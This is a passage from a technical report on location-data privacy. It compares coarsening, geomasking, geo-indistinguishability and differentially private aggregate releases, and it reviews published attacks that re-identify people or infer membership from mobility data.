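U(1) is the share of people whom a few points single out at the original resolution, and r is how many times coarser the data become, counting both area and time. A share of 95% would still be 60% in data a hundred times coarser. Halving the original share requires an r of 2^10, or 1,024, for example by making areas 32 times larger and intervals 32 times longer. Starting from a square kilometre and an hour, a release would show only which 32 square kilometres a person was in during some 32-hour period, and a city could learn nothing about commuting from it. The formula is an approximate fit and may not hold that far from the data.

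This is also a problem for the legal definitions, because they apply to one position at a time. California's circle is about as large as the area a mobile network record often covers. So a company could coarsen its app data until it is no longer legally precise and still sell traces about as distinctive as the phone records in the 2013 study.

### Cells that hide the type of place

Database researchers proposed l-diversity for groups whose members all share the same secret. A group is l-diverse if its sensitive facts vary enough that none is a safe guess, and l is the amount of variety required. Bamba, Liu and colleagues applied the idea to cloaking in *PrivacyGrid* (2008), which lets users set k, l and the largest area they will accept.

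Abul and Gokce apply it to check-ins, where a logged-in user tells a service which place they are visiting. The service already knows who the user is, so they count places in each region and not people. A region with k = 5 contains at least five places. They then consider how popular each place is. If P(f) is the probability that a visitor to the region is at place f, the region is l-diverse when

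−Σ P(f) · ln P(f) ≥ ln l.

The left-hand side is the entropy of the visits, which measures how evenly they are spread. A region with five equally popular places has an entropy of exactly ln 5, so it is 5-diverse.

A region with varied places can still reveal private information if all of them are sensitive. If it contains a dialysis clinic, a cancer ward and a psychiatric hospital, it hides which one someone visited but reveals that they are probably ill. Abul and Gokce therefore let each user rate every place from 0 (harmless) to 1 (very sensitive) and set a limit τ for the region. The simpler version of the rule limits the average rating to τ. The stronger version weights each rating by the place's share of visits.

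Suppose a region contains the teacher's clinic, rated 1, and four shops, rated 0. The table compares two patterns of visits.

| Visits | Equally popular places with the same entropy | Average rating | Weighted rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% to each place | 5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 80% to the clinic, 5% to each shop | 2.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

In the second case, an attacker can guess the clinic and be right four times out of five. With k = 5 and τ = 0.5, the region still passes the simpler rules but fails the stronger ones, because it has too little variety for even l = 3 and its weighted rating is over the limit.

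A program builds the regions by starting with the whole city and halving each rectangle, vertically or horizontally, as long as both halves pass the chosen rules. It does this in advance, so the user's phone only has to look up its own region, and no server has to track everyone in real time. A user can have a strict map for one service and a looser one for another.

Abul and Gokce tested the method on Foursquare check-ins, 227,428 from New York and 573,703 from Tokyo. Weighting by popularity generally made the regions larger. For reference, they also ran PROBE, an earlier method that builds regions by merging small cells. On the Tokyo data, PROBE produced a single region covering the entire dataset, which they attributed to the density of the data and the fairly high sensitivity ratings they had assigned. They measured running time and the number and size of the regions, but not how often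 an attacker would guess correctly.

The entropy rule also allows an attacker more certainty than its name suggests. Suppose one place in a region gets half of the visits and seven others share the rest equally. The region's entropy is above ln 5, so it passes as 5-diverse, but an attacker who guesses the popular place is right half of the time rather than one time in five. A cap on any single place's share of visits would prevent this.

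The method was designed for occasional check-ins and works less well on a continuous trace. The program allows the phone to send its exact position in any region that contains no listed place, since nobody can check in there. In a trace, those positions would show the route to and from the clinic's region. Abul and Gokce acknowledge that any fixed map of regions needs extra protection when one user sends several requests along a journey.

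Repeated visits are harder to hide. Many dialysis patients have treatment three times a week for about four hours. If a trace shows the teacher in one region for four hours every Tuesday, Thursday and Saturday, the clinic is the obvious explanation, even if the region also contains many shops. The popularity figures come from everyone's check-ins and don't measure how long one person stays or how regularly they return.

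For a single position sent to a weather app, coarsening is easy and usually good enough. For the city's commuting release, Golle and Partridge's figures for census tracts suggest that it helps meet the first requirement, that nobody can put a name to a trace. It does not meet the second, because a colleague who knows where the teacher lives and works, and has seen her in town a few times, could still find her trace and read the treatment schedule from it.

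## Add random noise to each reported location

A program adds noise to a location by moving it at random. The new location is still precise but probably wrong, whereas a coarsened location is correct but vague. Health researchers were moving the dots on maps of patients' homes for more than a decade before anyone developed a mathematical guarantee for the practice.

### Geomasking and the donut method

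Epidemiologists map patients' homes to find clusters of disease, but an accurately placed dot can reveal a patient's address. *Privacy risk in GeoData* (Abdollahi Lorestani, Ranbaduge and Rakotoarivelo, 2024) cites a 2006 study that correctly identified more than 70% of the addresses on a published map. Geomasking means moving the dots before publishing the map.

Some early masking methods shifted, rotated or stretched the whole map, so anyone who worked out where a few dots belonged could reverse the change for all of them. Random perturbation moves each dot separately, so finding one patient does not expose the others. But it can move a dot by any distance up to a maximum, so some dots hardly move.

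Hampton, Fitch and colleagues (2010), in *Mapping Health Data*, tested a fix called the donut method, which also sets a minimum distance. The user chooses two numbers of people, say 100 and 1,000. The program draws two circles around the patient's home that contain about that many residents, then puts the dot at random in the ring between them. With these numbers, the ring lies 80 to 252 metres from the home in a city with 5,000 people per square kilometre, and 4 to 12.6 km away in countryside with 2 people per square kilometre.

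Hampton and colleagues compared the methods on simulated outbreaks in four counties, each with about 2,500 scattered cases and three clusters of 50. They scored privacy by counting the residents who lived closer to the patient's true home than the published dot was. The donut method raised the average score by 43% to 110% over random perturbation with the same maximum displacement. A standard cluster-finding program missed slightly more of the clustered cases, and its sensitivity fell by at most 4.8%. They also kept every dot inside its original census block group to keep local totals correct, so anyone reading the map can still see each patient's true block group.

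*Ensuring Confidentiality of Geocoded Health Data* reports that no standard exists for how far to move each point. It cites a study of emergency visits in Boston in which an average move of 250 metres gave 99% of addresses a k of at least 20. According to *Street masking*, some researchers use "donut" for a simpler method that applies the same minimum and maximum distances everywhere, which gives much less protection in the countryside. Swanlund and Schuurman (2025), in *MaskMyPy*, add that researchers disagree about whether to count people around the true home or around the published point. They prefer the published point, since that is what an attacker sees. In a demonstration with artificial data, they moved points by 20 to 200 metres, and a fifth of the points failed to reach even k = 5. They also found that results vary widely by chance, so they recommend running a mask many times before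 trusting it.

These scores measure how far the dots moved, so they do not limit what an attacker can conclude. Suppose an attacker knows that the ring runs from 80 to 252 metres. A house 250 metres from the dot could be the patient's, but houses 60 or 260 metres away could not. A second map of the same patients, with new random moves, rules out other houses. Because a dot can be possible for one house and impossible for its neighbour, no finite factor e^ε can bound the ratio of the two probabilities. The donut's minimum distance, which makes it look safer, is one reason it cannot provide this kind of guarantee.

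### Geo-indistinguishability

Ordinary differential privacy would be too strict for a person asking an app for nearby restaurants. The data is one person's position, so the definition would require the report to be almost equally likely wherever that person was, and the app would learn nothing useful. Geo-indistinguishability, which Andrés and colleagues introduced, relaxes the requirement with distance. Let x and x′ be two places where the person might be, and let d(x, x′) be the distance between them. A randomised procedure M is ε-geo-indistinguishable if, for every such pair and every set S of possible reports,

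Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^(ε·d(x, x′)) · Pr[M(x′) ∈ S].

ε is now measured per unit of distance, so its value depends on the unit. An ε of 0.1 per metre is the same as 100 per kilometre, and neither is comparable with the ε of a published count. Users therefore usually choose a radius and a factor, then calculate ε from them. If the schoolteacher wants the probability of any given reported location to differ by a factor of at most 2 between two places 200 metres apart, then ε = ln 2 / 200 m, or about 0.0035 per metre.

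The table shows what that choice permits at other distances. The last column applies to an observer who thought two places were equally likely before seeing one report.

| Distance between the two places | Largest factor | Observer's greatest certainty afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 1.19 | 54% |
| 200 m | 2 | 67% |
| 430 m | 4.4 | 82% |
| 1 km | 32 | 97% |
| 2 km | 1,024 | 99.9% |

The teacher's mosque is 430 metres from her house, so a single report at 20:35 leaves real doubt about whether she went out. The clinic is 2.6 km from her school, and at that distance the permitted factor is over 8,000, so an observer may well be able to tell whether she stayed late at work on Tuesday. The definition permits this on purpose, because an app that could not distinguish one side of town from the other could not recommend a restaurant.

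The inequality holds whatever the observer already knows, but it limits only what the report adds to that knowledge. Andrés and colleagues give the example of someone who knows that a user is at an airport but not which one. Any report accurate enough to find a restaurant reveals the city, and therefore the airport. It is harder to say what such a guarantee means for a user's religion or illness.

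### Planar Laplace noise

To satisfy the inequality, Andrés and colleagues use a two-dimensional version of the Laplace distribution. If the true position is x, the probability density of reporting a point z is

(ε²/2π) · e^(−ε·d(x, z)).

The density is highest at the true position and halves every 200 metres from there. It depends only on distance, so a program can draw the direction and the distance separately. Here is one draw for the teacher at the clinic, 1,250 metres west and 2,060 metres north of the station.

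1. The phone draws an angle, with every direction equally likely. Suppose it gets 310° anticlockwise from east, which is roughly south-east.
2. It draws a number p between 0 and 1, say 0.60, and finds the distance r that a report stays within with probability p. That means solving 1 − (1 + εr)·e^(−εr) = p. The solution is r = −(1/ε)·(W₋₁((p − 1)/e) + 1), where e is 2.718… and W₋₁ is one branch of the Lambert W function, which many numerical libraries include. For p = 0.60, r is 584 metres.
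3. It moves the position by that distance and angle, 375 metres east and 447 metres south, to a point 875 metres west and 1,613 metres north of the station.
4. It rounds the result to a grid. With 100-metre steps, it reports 900 metres west and 1,600 metres north. If the point had landed off the edge of the map, the phone would have used the nearest grid point on it.

The average displacement is 2/ε, or 577 metres. Half of all reports land within 484 metres of the true location, and 5% land more than 1,369 metres away. About one in 75 lands within 50 metres, which the donut method would forbid. These close reports don't weaken the guarantee, because the observer cannot tell which ones they are.

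The protection depends on how the noise is implemented. Adding separate one-dimensional Laplace noise for east–west and north–south, at the same ε, would protect less well along diagonals. The edge of the map has to be fixed in advance. Discarding any report more than 1 km from the true position, to spare users the worst errors, would let an observer rule out some places completely, as with the donut. Computers also store numbers with limited precision, which makes the distribution slightly irregular far from the centre. Andrés and colleagues compensate with a little extra noise, which is negligible with standard double-precision numbers.

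They also compared this noise with cloaking, which they did by dividing a map into 300-metre squares and reporting the centre of the user's square. They set the noise to have the same average displacement, 107 metres. They tried three scenarios for where the user was likely to be, and in all of them an attacker's best guess was further from the user's true location with the noise than with cloaking. A method tailored to exactly what the attacker knows could protect the user even better, but few people know what that is.

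### Repeated reports from one place

Noise that hides a single report does not hide a place someone reports from regularly. If the teacher's phone draws fresh noise every night at home, the errors point in different directions and mostly cancel when someone averages the reports. The error of the average shrinks as one over the square root of the number of reports, while the privacy budgets add up. The middle column below gives the standard deviation of the average in the east–west direction, which is the same as in the north–south direction.

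| Reports from home | Error of the average, per axis | Factor permitted between homes 200 m apart |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 m | 2 |
| 10 | 158 m | 1,024 |
| 30 | 91 m | about 1 billion |
| 365 | 26 m | more than 10^109 |

After about three months of nightly reports, their average has an even chance of lying within 61 metres of her house. Krumm's best rule achieved the same accuracy with unprotected GPS data from cars. An attacker who used a better statistical estimate than the average could cut the error by roughly 18%.

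In *Re-identification of home addresses from spatial locations anonymized by Gaussian skew*, Cassa, Wieland and Mandl (2008) demonstrated the problem on health maps. They generated 10,000 artificial patients in Boston and masked the same addresses 50 times, with noise from a bell curve scaled to population density. One masked copy put patients 0.69 km from home on average. Averaging ten copies reduced this to 0.2 km, and averaging fifty reduced it to 0.1 km. Noise spread evenly over a square protected the addresses no better. The attack works only if the attacker can match each patient's records across copies. In a location trace this is easy, since the night-time positions are probably from home.

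Andrés and colleagues define the distance between two traces as the largest distance between corresponding points. Adding independent noise with budget ε to each of n points gives the whole trace a budget of nε. The teacher's Tuesday has five entries, so two versions of it that differ by up to 200 metres at every entry can produce the same reported trace with probabilities that differ by a factor of 32. To reduce that factor to 2, the phone would have to use a fifth of the budget for each entry, which would increase the average displacement to 2.9 km, slightly more than the 2.8 km length of her journey to work.

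### Reusing a noisy answer

The obvious remedy is to draw the noise for her home once, store the result and report it every night, since averaging identical points reveals nothing new. Cassa and colleagues recommend something similar for health data: limit the number of masked versions, and if a second recipient needs a more heavily masked copy, add noise to the first masked copy, not the original. Someone who obtains both copies learns no more than they would from the first alone.

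Reusing a noisy point also leaks information, as *A Predictive Differentially-Private Mechanism for Mobility Traces* (Chatzikokolakis, Palamidessi and Stronati, 2013) explains. If the phone repeats a point whenever the user stays put and draws a new one whenever they move, a repeated point reveals that they have not moved. Walking to the building next door would change the report completely, although the definition requires nearby places to produce similar reports. Stored points also make habits easier to see. If the same coordinates turn up every Tuesday, Thursday and Saturday afternoon, an observer can work out the teacher's treatment schedule without knowing exactly where the treatment is. The coordinates can even link her records after the data holder removes her code, because few other people's phones will have drawn the same point.

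Chatzikokolakis and colleagues avoid part of this problem by making the decision to reuse a point private as well. In their method, the phone predicts the next report from earlier reports, which are already public. It then checks whether the prediction is close enough to the true position, with a noisy test that nearby places pass with similar probabilities. If the prediction passes, the phone reports it, and only the test adds to the privacy loss. Otherwise the phone reports the true position with fresh noise, which adds further privacy loss.

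On two sets of GPS traces from Beijing, one of them from taxis, this method reduced the average error by up to 40% or the rate of privacy budget use by up to 64%. It could cover 30 requests, enough for a full day by the paper's estimate, or reduce an error of 5 km to 3 km. An error of 3 km is still too large to map commuting in a small city, though it is fine for a weather forecast. If someone's movements are hard to predict, the phone can also use privacy budget on many failed tests and do worse than with independent noise.

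Another remedy is a fence around home or work. In *Constructing elastic distinguishability metrics for location privacy* (2015), Chatzikokolakis, Palamidessi and Stronati set the distance between any two points inside the fence to zero. The probabilities of producing a given report from those two points can then differ by a factor of at most e^0, or 1, so they are equal, and they stay equal after any number of reports. Over time an observer will work out where the fence is, but not where in it the person lives. A fence around the clinic would not hide a visit if the clinic were the only likely destination inside it, and a cloaked area has the same weakness.

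None of these methods is enough to protect the city's release of commuting traces. Adding new noise to each report exposes people's homes within months, reusing stored noise exposes their schedules, and the prediction method still uses up privacy budget every day.

### How much privacy a factor of 2 buys

Oya, Troncoso and Pérez-González (2017), in *Is Geo-Indistinguishability What You Are Looking for?*, complain that researchers adopted the definition without asking what its numbers mean. They translate it into the success rate of an attacker who has to choose between two places, thinks them equally likely, and sees one report. The attacker's probability of being wrong is at least

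1 / (1 + e^(ε·d(x, x′))).

This form of the inequality is easier to judge. With the teacher's factor of 2, the attacker can guess correctly between two places 200 metres apart up to 67% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Published studies have used factors from 1.4 to 10, at various radii. The table applies five factors in that range at 200 metres.

| Factor at 200 m | Attacker right at most | Average displacement | 5% of reports are further than |
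|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 58% | 1,189 m | 2,820 m |
| 1.5 | 60% | 986 m | 2,340 m |
| 2 | 67% | 577 m | 1,369 m |
| 4 | 80% | 289 m | 684 m |
| 10 | 91% | 174 m | 412 m |

Limiting the attacker to 60% therefore requires an average error of about 1 km, five times the protected radius. A privacy budget of 0.01 between places 100 metres apart, a strictness common in differentially private statistics, would raise the average error to 20 km. Oya and colleagues explain that differential privacy works well for counts because one person barely changes a count of thousands. A report of one person's position depends entirely on that person, so it needs far more noise.

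They also tested whether other kinds of noise would do better for the same average displacement. In 20,000 simulated reports at each setting, noise from a two-dimensional bell curve (Gaussian noise) and noise spread evenly over a circle both made the attacker wrong more often on average than Laplace noise did. Laplace noise did better only where the two places were so far apart that the attacker was right more than 90% of the time with any method. It also produced more extreme errors. The worst 5% of its reports were displaced by more than 2.37 times the average, compared with 1.95 times for Gaussian noise and 1.46 times for the circle.

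Laplace noise does worse on average because of the same shape that gives it a guarantee. Suppose an attacker is comparing the true place with an alternative nearby. If a Laplace report lands directly beyond the true place, on the side away from the alternative, it makes the true place look more likely by the full permitted factor, however far out it lands. A Gaussian report in that direction gives the true place only a slight advantage when it lands close by, but the advantage grows without limit with distance. With an average displacement of 577 metres, about one Gaussian report in 200 lands at least 1.5 km out. A Gaussian report 1.5 km out in the least favourable direction makes the true place look 4.5 times as likely as a place 200 metres away, compared with twice as likely under Laplace noise. With evenly spread noise, a report can rule out the alternative altogether.

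The choice depends on whether the user cares about the average report or the worst one. For a single restaurant search, a rare factor of 4.5 is a minor drawback, and Gaussian noise seems the better choice. The guarantee of geo-indistinguishability is more useful when someone has to add up the exposure over many reports, or defend a release against an attacker whose knowledge they cannot predict. Oya and colleagues would keep geo-indistinguishability, but they want its users to set its privacy parameter deliberately and understand how much protection it provides.

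### Getting more use out of the same noise

Remapping can remove some of the error that the noise adds. A noisy point may land in a lake or on a railway line, where the person almost certainly is not. Remapping moves it to the spot that minimises the expected error, given public data on which places are popular. It uses only the noisy point and the popularity data, so the privacy guarantee is unaffected. Oya and colleagues tested this on check-ins from the social network Gowalla, using 80% of the users to measure popularity and the others to measure the error. Remapping reduced the average error by 37% to 47%. Holding an attacker to 60% at 200 metres then meant an average error of about 600 metres instead of 1 km. The largest errors hardly improved, and 5% of reports were still more than 2 km out. The benefit also depends on how closely the popularity data resembles the user's own habits.

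For searches, the phone can get more accurate results by downloading extra data. If the teacher wants restaurants within 300 metres and uses her factor of 2, her phone requests everything within about 1.7 km of the noisy point and discards results too far from her true position. In 95% of cases, the larger circle contains the entire 300-metre circle around her. Andrés and colleagues estimated that this would take about 974 kilobytes of extra data in Paris and 156 kilobytes in Buenos Aires, which is trivial for a current phone. The search radius has to stay fixed, because widening it when the noisy point lands far from her would reveal how far away she was. This largely answers Oya and colleagues' objection for restaurant searches, but it doesn't help with a published trace, which consists of the noisy points themselves.

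Another inefficiency is that the noise is the same size in a village as in central Paris. In 2015, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues addressed this with elastic metrics, which stretch or shrink distance to suit each area. They divided 5,600 square kilometres around Paris into 562,500 cells and gave each a score, its "privacy mass", based on what OpenStreetMap, a free public map, shows there. An algorithm then connected cells until every one had enough privacy mass within each level of the new distance. Computing the distances took less than a day. In tests on check-ins from two social networks, the noise grew outside the city centre and gave adequate privacy in both dense and sparse areas, whereas uniform noise could not suit both. Reports from the countryside are less accurate as a result, as they are with the donut method and Android's new cells.

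Researchers have since tried many other measures of distance. *A Decade of Metric Differential Privacy* (Xie, Yu and colleagues, 2025) covers work from 2013 to 2024 on the general form of the definition, which allows any measure of distance between inputs, including one between words. Most of that work concerns location. A 2019 method for cars replaces straight-line distance with the shortest route by road, since two points on opposite banks of a river may be far apart for a driver. Other methods shape the noise to the direction in which a community's locations spread out, or let users choose which places must be hard to tell apart. A 2024 method applies the idea to time and alters the reported time of a visit instead of its location.

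The most accurate methods divide the map into cells and use a program, rather than a fixed noise curve, to calculate the probability of reporting each cell for each true cell. The program minimises the loss of usefulness while satisfying the inequality. This helps because some errors matter more than others. Sending a taxi to the wrong side of a motorway is much worse than sending it to the wrong end of a street. But the basic version needs one inequality for every combination of two possible true cells and one cell the phone could report. An 8 km square in 100-metre cells has 6,400 cells, which makes about 260 billion inequalities. Xie and colleagues describe ways to split the problem into smaller ones, or to use this method only where accuracy matters most and simpler noise elsewhere, but they conclude that such methods still work only for small sets of locations. Of the 132 works they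 collected, 70 use Laplace noise, largely because it is simple and fast.

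## Publish counts of people instead of individual records

A city can often study commuting using only totals, such as 40 people in the dialysis clinic's square between 16:00 and 17:00, without anyone's trace. A table of totals contains no codes or routes, so nobody can find the schoolteacher's row and follow it from the school to the clinic. But an attacker can still learn about individuals from exact totals, and can sometimes rebuild whole traces.

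The simplest leak comes from subtracting one count from another. Suppose the city publishes the count of 40, and a consultant using the same data reports 39 after leaving out the residents of one street. One person from that street was at the clinic, and a colleague who knows that the teacher lives there can narrow the visitor down to a short list that includes her. The colleague can also learn from a count of zero. If the colleague saw her in a park on Saturday at 15:00 and the count for that square and hour is zero, her phone is not in the data.

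### Rebuilding traces from totals

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Trajectory Recovery From Ash*, rebuilt individual traces using only the number of phones at each mobile mast every half hour. They used two datasets from a Chinese city with more than 8,000 masts. One covered 100,000 of a mobile operator's customers for a week, and the other 15,500 app users for two weeks.

Their program assumes that people stay put at night and keep moving in the same direction at the same speed during the day. At each step, it matches current positions to the next set of positions to minimize the total error across everyone. It then joins each day's trace to the trace from the next day with the most similar mix of places.

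The rebuilt traces had the right mast for 91% of the half-hours in the app data and 73% in the operator data. The traces had no names, but more than 95% were unique by their two most visited places, which are usually home and work. Coarsening the operator data did not stop the attack. When Xu and colleagues merged the masts into districts of about 100, accuracy rose from 73% to 89%, because a vaguer position is easier to guess, while the share of traces unique by two places fell from 95% to 62%. When they used three-hour intervals instead of half-hours, accuracy rose from 73% to 82% and uniqueness from 95% to 98%.

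These accuracies overstate the threat to privacy. App users produced 76% of their records at a single mast, so a program that guessed each user's main mast every time would already score well. The operator's customers moved around more, with only 36% of records at their main mast, which makes the 73% more impressive. But in a separate test of dataset size, Xu and colleagues report an accuracy of only about 50% for 100,000 users, which is hard to reconcile with the 73%.

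The original data are not public, so D'Silva, Shahi and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying Trajectory Recovery From Ash*, rewrote the program and ran it on public data. Its best result was 41%, for 38 people in Beijing. An improved version, which also learned the order in which people tend to visit places, reached 54% for a similar group of 37 people but no more than 32% for 197 taxis in Porto. These groups are tiny, and the researchers had to shift the dates of the Beijing traces to make them overlap. Still, they have good grounds for concluding that the original data suited the attack unusually well. The method needs exact counts in which the same people all appear at every time step, and few real releases provide that.

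### Combining totals with what an attacker already knows

An attacker who knows something about a person's habits can use totals to infer more. *What Does The Crowd Say About You?* (Pyrgelis, Troncoso and De Cristofaro, 2017) measured this with the 10,000 busiest Oyster cards, which Londoners use to pay for public transport, from March 2010. The attacker knew how often each cardholder had used each station over three weeks, and tried to infer their hourly pattern of station use in the fourth. The attacker's average error, on a scale from 0 (perfect reconstruction) to 1 (worst possible), was 0.37 without the totals and 0.15 with the hourly total for every station.

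Attackers who already knew more gained less from the totals. Someone who knew each person's usual stations for every hour of the week started with an error of 0.19, and the totals reduced it by 27%. Someone with a full record of the previous week gained 5% at most. The totals were also less useful against 534 San Francisco taxis, whose routes depend on their passengers. An attacker who knew how often each taxi visited each area had an error of 0.65 without the totals and 0.56 at best with them.

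Much of what these attackers learn is general knowledge about when and where Londoners travel. Removing one card out of 10,000 would barely change the totals, so an attacker would learn nearly as much about its owner without it. Differential privacy limits only how much one person's data can change the results. This helps explain why Pyrgelis and colleagues found that it gave little extra protection here until the noise made the data useless.

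### Detecting one person in the totals

Membership inference means determining whether a given person's data is in a dataset. This hardly matters if the dataset covers everyone in a city, but if the city publishes totals for a patient transport scheme, learning that the teacher's data is included reveals that she is a patient.

*Knock Knock, Who's There?* (Pyrgelis, Troncoso and De Cristofaro, 2017) was the first paper to test whether an attacker can tell if a particular person's data is included in location totals. The attacker trains a classifier on practice totals, half of which include the target's trace, and then applies it to the published totals. When the attacker could build practice totals from the traces of 1,100 Oyster cards, including the target's, the best classifier had an average AUC of 0.99 for totals over 10 people, 0.83 for 100 and not much above 0.5 (chance) for 1,000.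 Larger groups were vulnerable only if the attacker had earlier totals for the same groups and knew whether the target was in each, in which case the AUC was 0.99 even for 9,500 people.

In *A Zero Auxiliary Knowledge Membership Inference Attack on Aggregate Location Data*, Guan, Cretu and colleagues (2024) call that last scenario unrealistic because nobody publishes who is in each group. But they found that totals for groups of 1,000 people are still not safe. Their attacker knows only the target's movements and, with no other real traces to practise on, uses artificial ones generated from the published totals. The researchers tested this on a month of hourly phone records from about 11,000 people in a Latin American city and a week of tweets from 4,840 people in Milan. With exact totals, the attack's AUC was at least 0.99 on both datasets. An attacker with thousands of real traces did no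 better.

It is unclear how much of the increase since 2017 comes from the method and how much from the data. The newer attack checks for telltale zeros and uses every hourly count, while the older one reduced each station's week to seven summary figures.

Hiding small counts helped only when it removed nearly all the non-zero counts. When Guan and colleagues replaced every count of 5 or less with zero, the AUC fell below 0.55, but this erased 99% of them in the phone data.

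A failed attack is weak evidence that published counts are safe, because a better attack may exist. Liu, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *Sub-optimal Learning in Meta-Classifier Attacks*, found that the small neural networks in earlier studies had learned only to add up the counts for the places and hours the target visited. One extreme value of Laplace noise can outweigh the rest of that sum. An attack that judges each count separately and then tallies the judgments works better, so the earlier studies had underestimated the risk. Each extra hour in which the target appears gives the attacker more evidence.

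### The steps of a private release

Differential privacy limits all of these membership attacks, including ones nobody has invented yet, but only if the publisher accounts for everything a person contributes. Google's COVID-19 Community Mobility Reports are an example. From April 2020, they showed health authorities how much people's movements had changed, using data from people who had switched on Google's Location History. Aktay, Bavadekar and colleagues (2020) describe the procedure in *Google COVID-19 Community Mobility Reports*.

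The publisher first chooses the table's areas, times and categories without looking at the data, then adds noise to every cell, including the empty ones. If it published only the cells with visitors, a cell's presence in the table would reveal that someone had been there. Google counted visitors per day at three geographic levels: countries, large regions such as US states, and smaller ones such as counties. It used seven categories of public place, including groceries, parks and transit. None of them covers clinics or places of worship, so the counts would not include the teacher's most sensitive visits.

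The publisher also has to choose the unit of privacy, which is what one budget covers. It can be a single visit, a person's day, or everything a person contributes. Google chose a person's day.

Next, the publisher caps each person's contributions, because the noise must be large enough to hide the largest change one person can cause. Google counted each person at most once per category and area, and in at most four category-area pairs per day at each geographic level. Someone who visited all seven categories in two countries on the same day would produce 14 country-level pairs, and the program would keep four at random. The cap hardly affected accuracy, since 99% of US users averaged three pairs or fewer at county level.

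Choosing a cap is harder when people contribute more data. For a table of weekly trips with ε = 1 per person per week, a cap of 5 trips per person requires noise with a scale of 5, which keeps 95% of errors within 15 trips. With a cap of 70, 95% of errors are within 210 trips. But the lower cap discards most of the trips made by couriers and others who travel a lot.

The program then adds Laplace noise to each count. Google used a scale of 9.09 for countries and large regions (ε = 0.11 per count) and 4.55 for counties (ε = 0.22). At county level, the noise changes 95% of counts by no more than 14 people, which is negligible for a count of 10,000 but serious for a count of 120.

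To calculate average hours at home, the program first subtracts 12 from each person's figure, which can be anywhere from 0 to 24. One person can then change the sum by at most 12 hours instead of 24, so the sum needs half as much noise. The program adds separate noise to the sum and to the number of people, divides the noisy sum by the noisy count, and adds the 12 back.

The publisher adds noise before deciding which figures to suppress. If it decided from the true counts, a cell could disappear whenever the teacher stayed at home, and the missing cell would reveal that she had. Google discarded every figure based on a noisy count of fewer than 100 people. It also published nothing for areas smaller than 3 square kilometres, though it could merge them with others. It withheld any percentage change that had a 5% or greater chance of being wrong by more than 10 percentage points. If the baseline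 is as uncertain as the daily count, a fall from 400 park visitors to 300 in a county would pass that test, but a fall from 200 to 150 would not. These checks rely only on noisy numbers, so they use none of the privacy budget.

Some publishers rely on a minimum count alone. *Protecting participants or population?* (2025) describes a table of trips as k-anonymous if it shows only routes with at least k trips. The paper tries to meet that standard for the actual population, not only for the people in the dataset. But without noise, an attacker can still subtract one large exact count from another.

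The last step is to add up the budget.

| Google's daily statistics | ε per count: country, large region, county | Most counts per person at each level | Total ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visitors to public places | 0.11, 0.11, 0.22 | 4 | 1.76 |
| Average hours at home | 0.11, 0.11, 0.22 | 1 | 0.44 |
| People at work for over an hour | 0.11, 0.11, 0.22 | 1 | 0.44 |
| All three | | | 2.64 |

Aktay and colleagues give the three parts of the daily privacy budget but not their sum, which is ε = 2.64. With that budget, including a person's day in the data can change the probability of any published result by a factor of up to 14. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that a particular person's day was in the data could be at most 93% sure after seeing the figures. Over a week, the budget reaches 18.5 and the permitted factor exceeds 100 million. Google also used a little more budget when it improved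 its methods. It multiplied later figures by correction factors, which typically used 10% of the usual budget, instead of recomputing old figures with the full budget.

A factor of 100 million is an upper limit, not an estimate of what an attacker could do. The large areas and harmless categories probably protected people more than the formal guarantee did.

### Choosing the unit of privacy

The same noise can give a small or large ε, depending on the unit being protected. Suppose a city adds noise with a scale of 2 to its hourly counts and counts at most 20 visits per person per day.

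| Unit of privacy | ε |
|---|---|
| One visit | 0.5 |
| One person's day | 10 |
| One person's 30-day month | 300 |

At this level of noise, Guan and colleagues' attack still had an AUC of at least 0.9 on the phone data. At ε = 1 per visit, with counts of 0 and 1 also hidden, the AUC was 0.84 even when the attacker knew only a random tenth of the target's visits. With ε = 1 or less per person per day, the AUC fell below 0.55. Guan and colleagues therefore recommend protecting at least a person's whole day.

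That protection requires a lot of noise. At ε = 1 and 20 visits a day, the noise has a scale of 20, and 5% of counts are wrong by more than 60 people. Errors that large are tolerable for a large district, but they make an hourly count at one antenna useless.

Better methods can protect people with less error. In *Knock Knock, Who's There?*, Pyrgelis and colleagues also tested noise that protected a person's entire week of Oyster card use, in totals over 9,500 people. At ε = 1, simple Laplace noise had an average error of about 82 times the counts. Another method first compressed each station's week into 25 numbers that describe its main repeating patterns, then added noise to those numbers. This cut the average error to 0.7 times the counts and removed 90% of the attacker's advantage over guessing. Noise that protected only single visits had an average error of 0.3 times the counts but removed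 only 38% of the advantage. Both percentages are for an attacker who trained on exact totals. At ε = 10, the compression method gave much less protection against an attacker who trained on noisy totals.

### The Google dataset whose ε covered one trip

*Hierarchical organization of urban mobility and its connection with city livability* (Bassolas, Barbosa-Filho and colleagues, 2019) quoted ε for the wrong unit. The paper used data from 300 million Google Maps users to study cities. For every week of a year, the dataset gave the number of people who had travelled from one area to another. Google had added Laplace noise with a scale of 1/0.66, or about 1.5, and removed counts below 100.

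The paper described this as differential privacy with ε = 0.66 and δ = 2.1 × 10⁻²⁹. The δ is a small allowance for outputs that break the e^ε limit. Here it matches the probability that noise lifts a count of 1 to the threshold of 100, and it is far too small to matter. The important claim was that the data would improve an attacker's certainty by at most about 16%. This follows from the definition, because an attacker who starts at 50% can reach at most

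e^0.66 / (1 + e^0.66) = 66%.

The calculation is right for someone who contributes one trip. *On the difficulty of achieving Differential Privacy in practice* (Houssiau, Rocher and de Montjoye, 2022) gave strong reasons to think some people had contributed more. The Atlanta data had 46,333 routes with at least 100 travellers each. At one trip per person, that would require 4.6 million contributors in a city of 5 million, although only 67% of US phone users had Google Maps as their main navigation app. Bassolas and colleagues later confirmed that each person contributed every trip they made in a week, counting repeated trips once.

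Houssiau and colleagues then tested the attacker that the original paper assumed. This attacker has every record except the victim's and knows which trips the victim made. Subtracting everyone else's trips from the published counts leaves only noise, or noise plus 1 on each of the victim's routes if the counts include the victim. A statistical test then picks the more likely explanation. One route provides little evidence because the noise is larger than 1, but the evidence builds up over many routes.

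The researchers ran the test 10,000 times for each number of trips from 0 to 70, using mobile phone records instead of Google's data. When a person made three different trips in a week, the attacker was right 70.5% of the time, above the promised limit of 66%. One of the researchers made 39 trips in a typical week, 32 of them different, which was enough for the attacker to detect him with 95.4% certainty.

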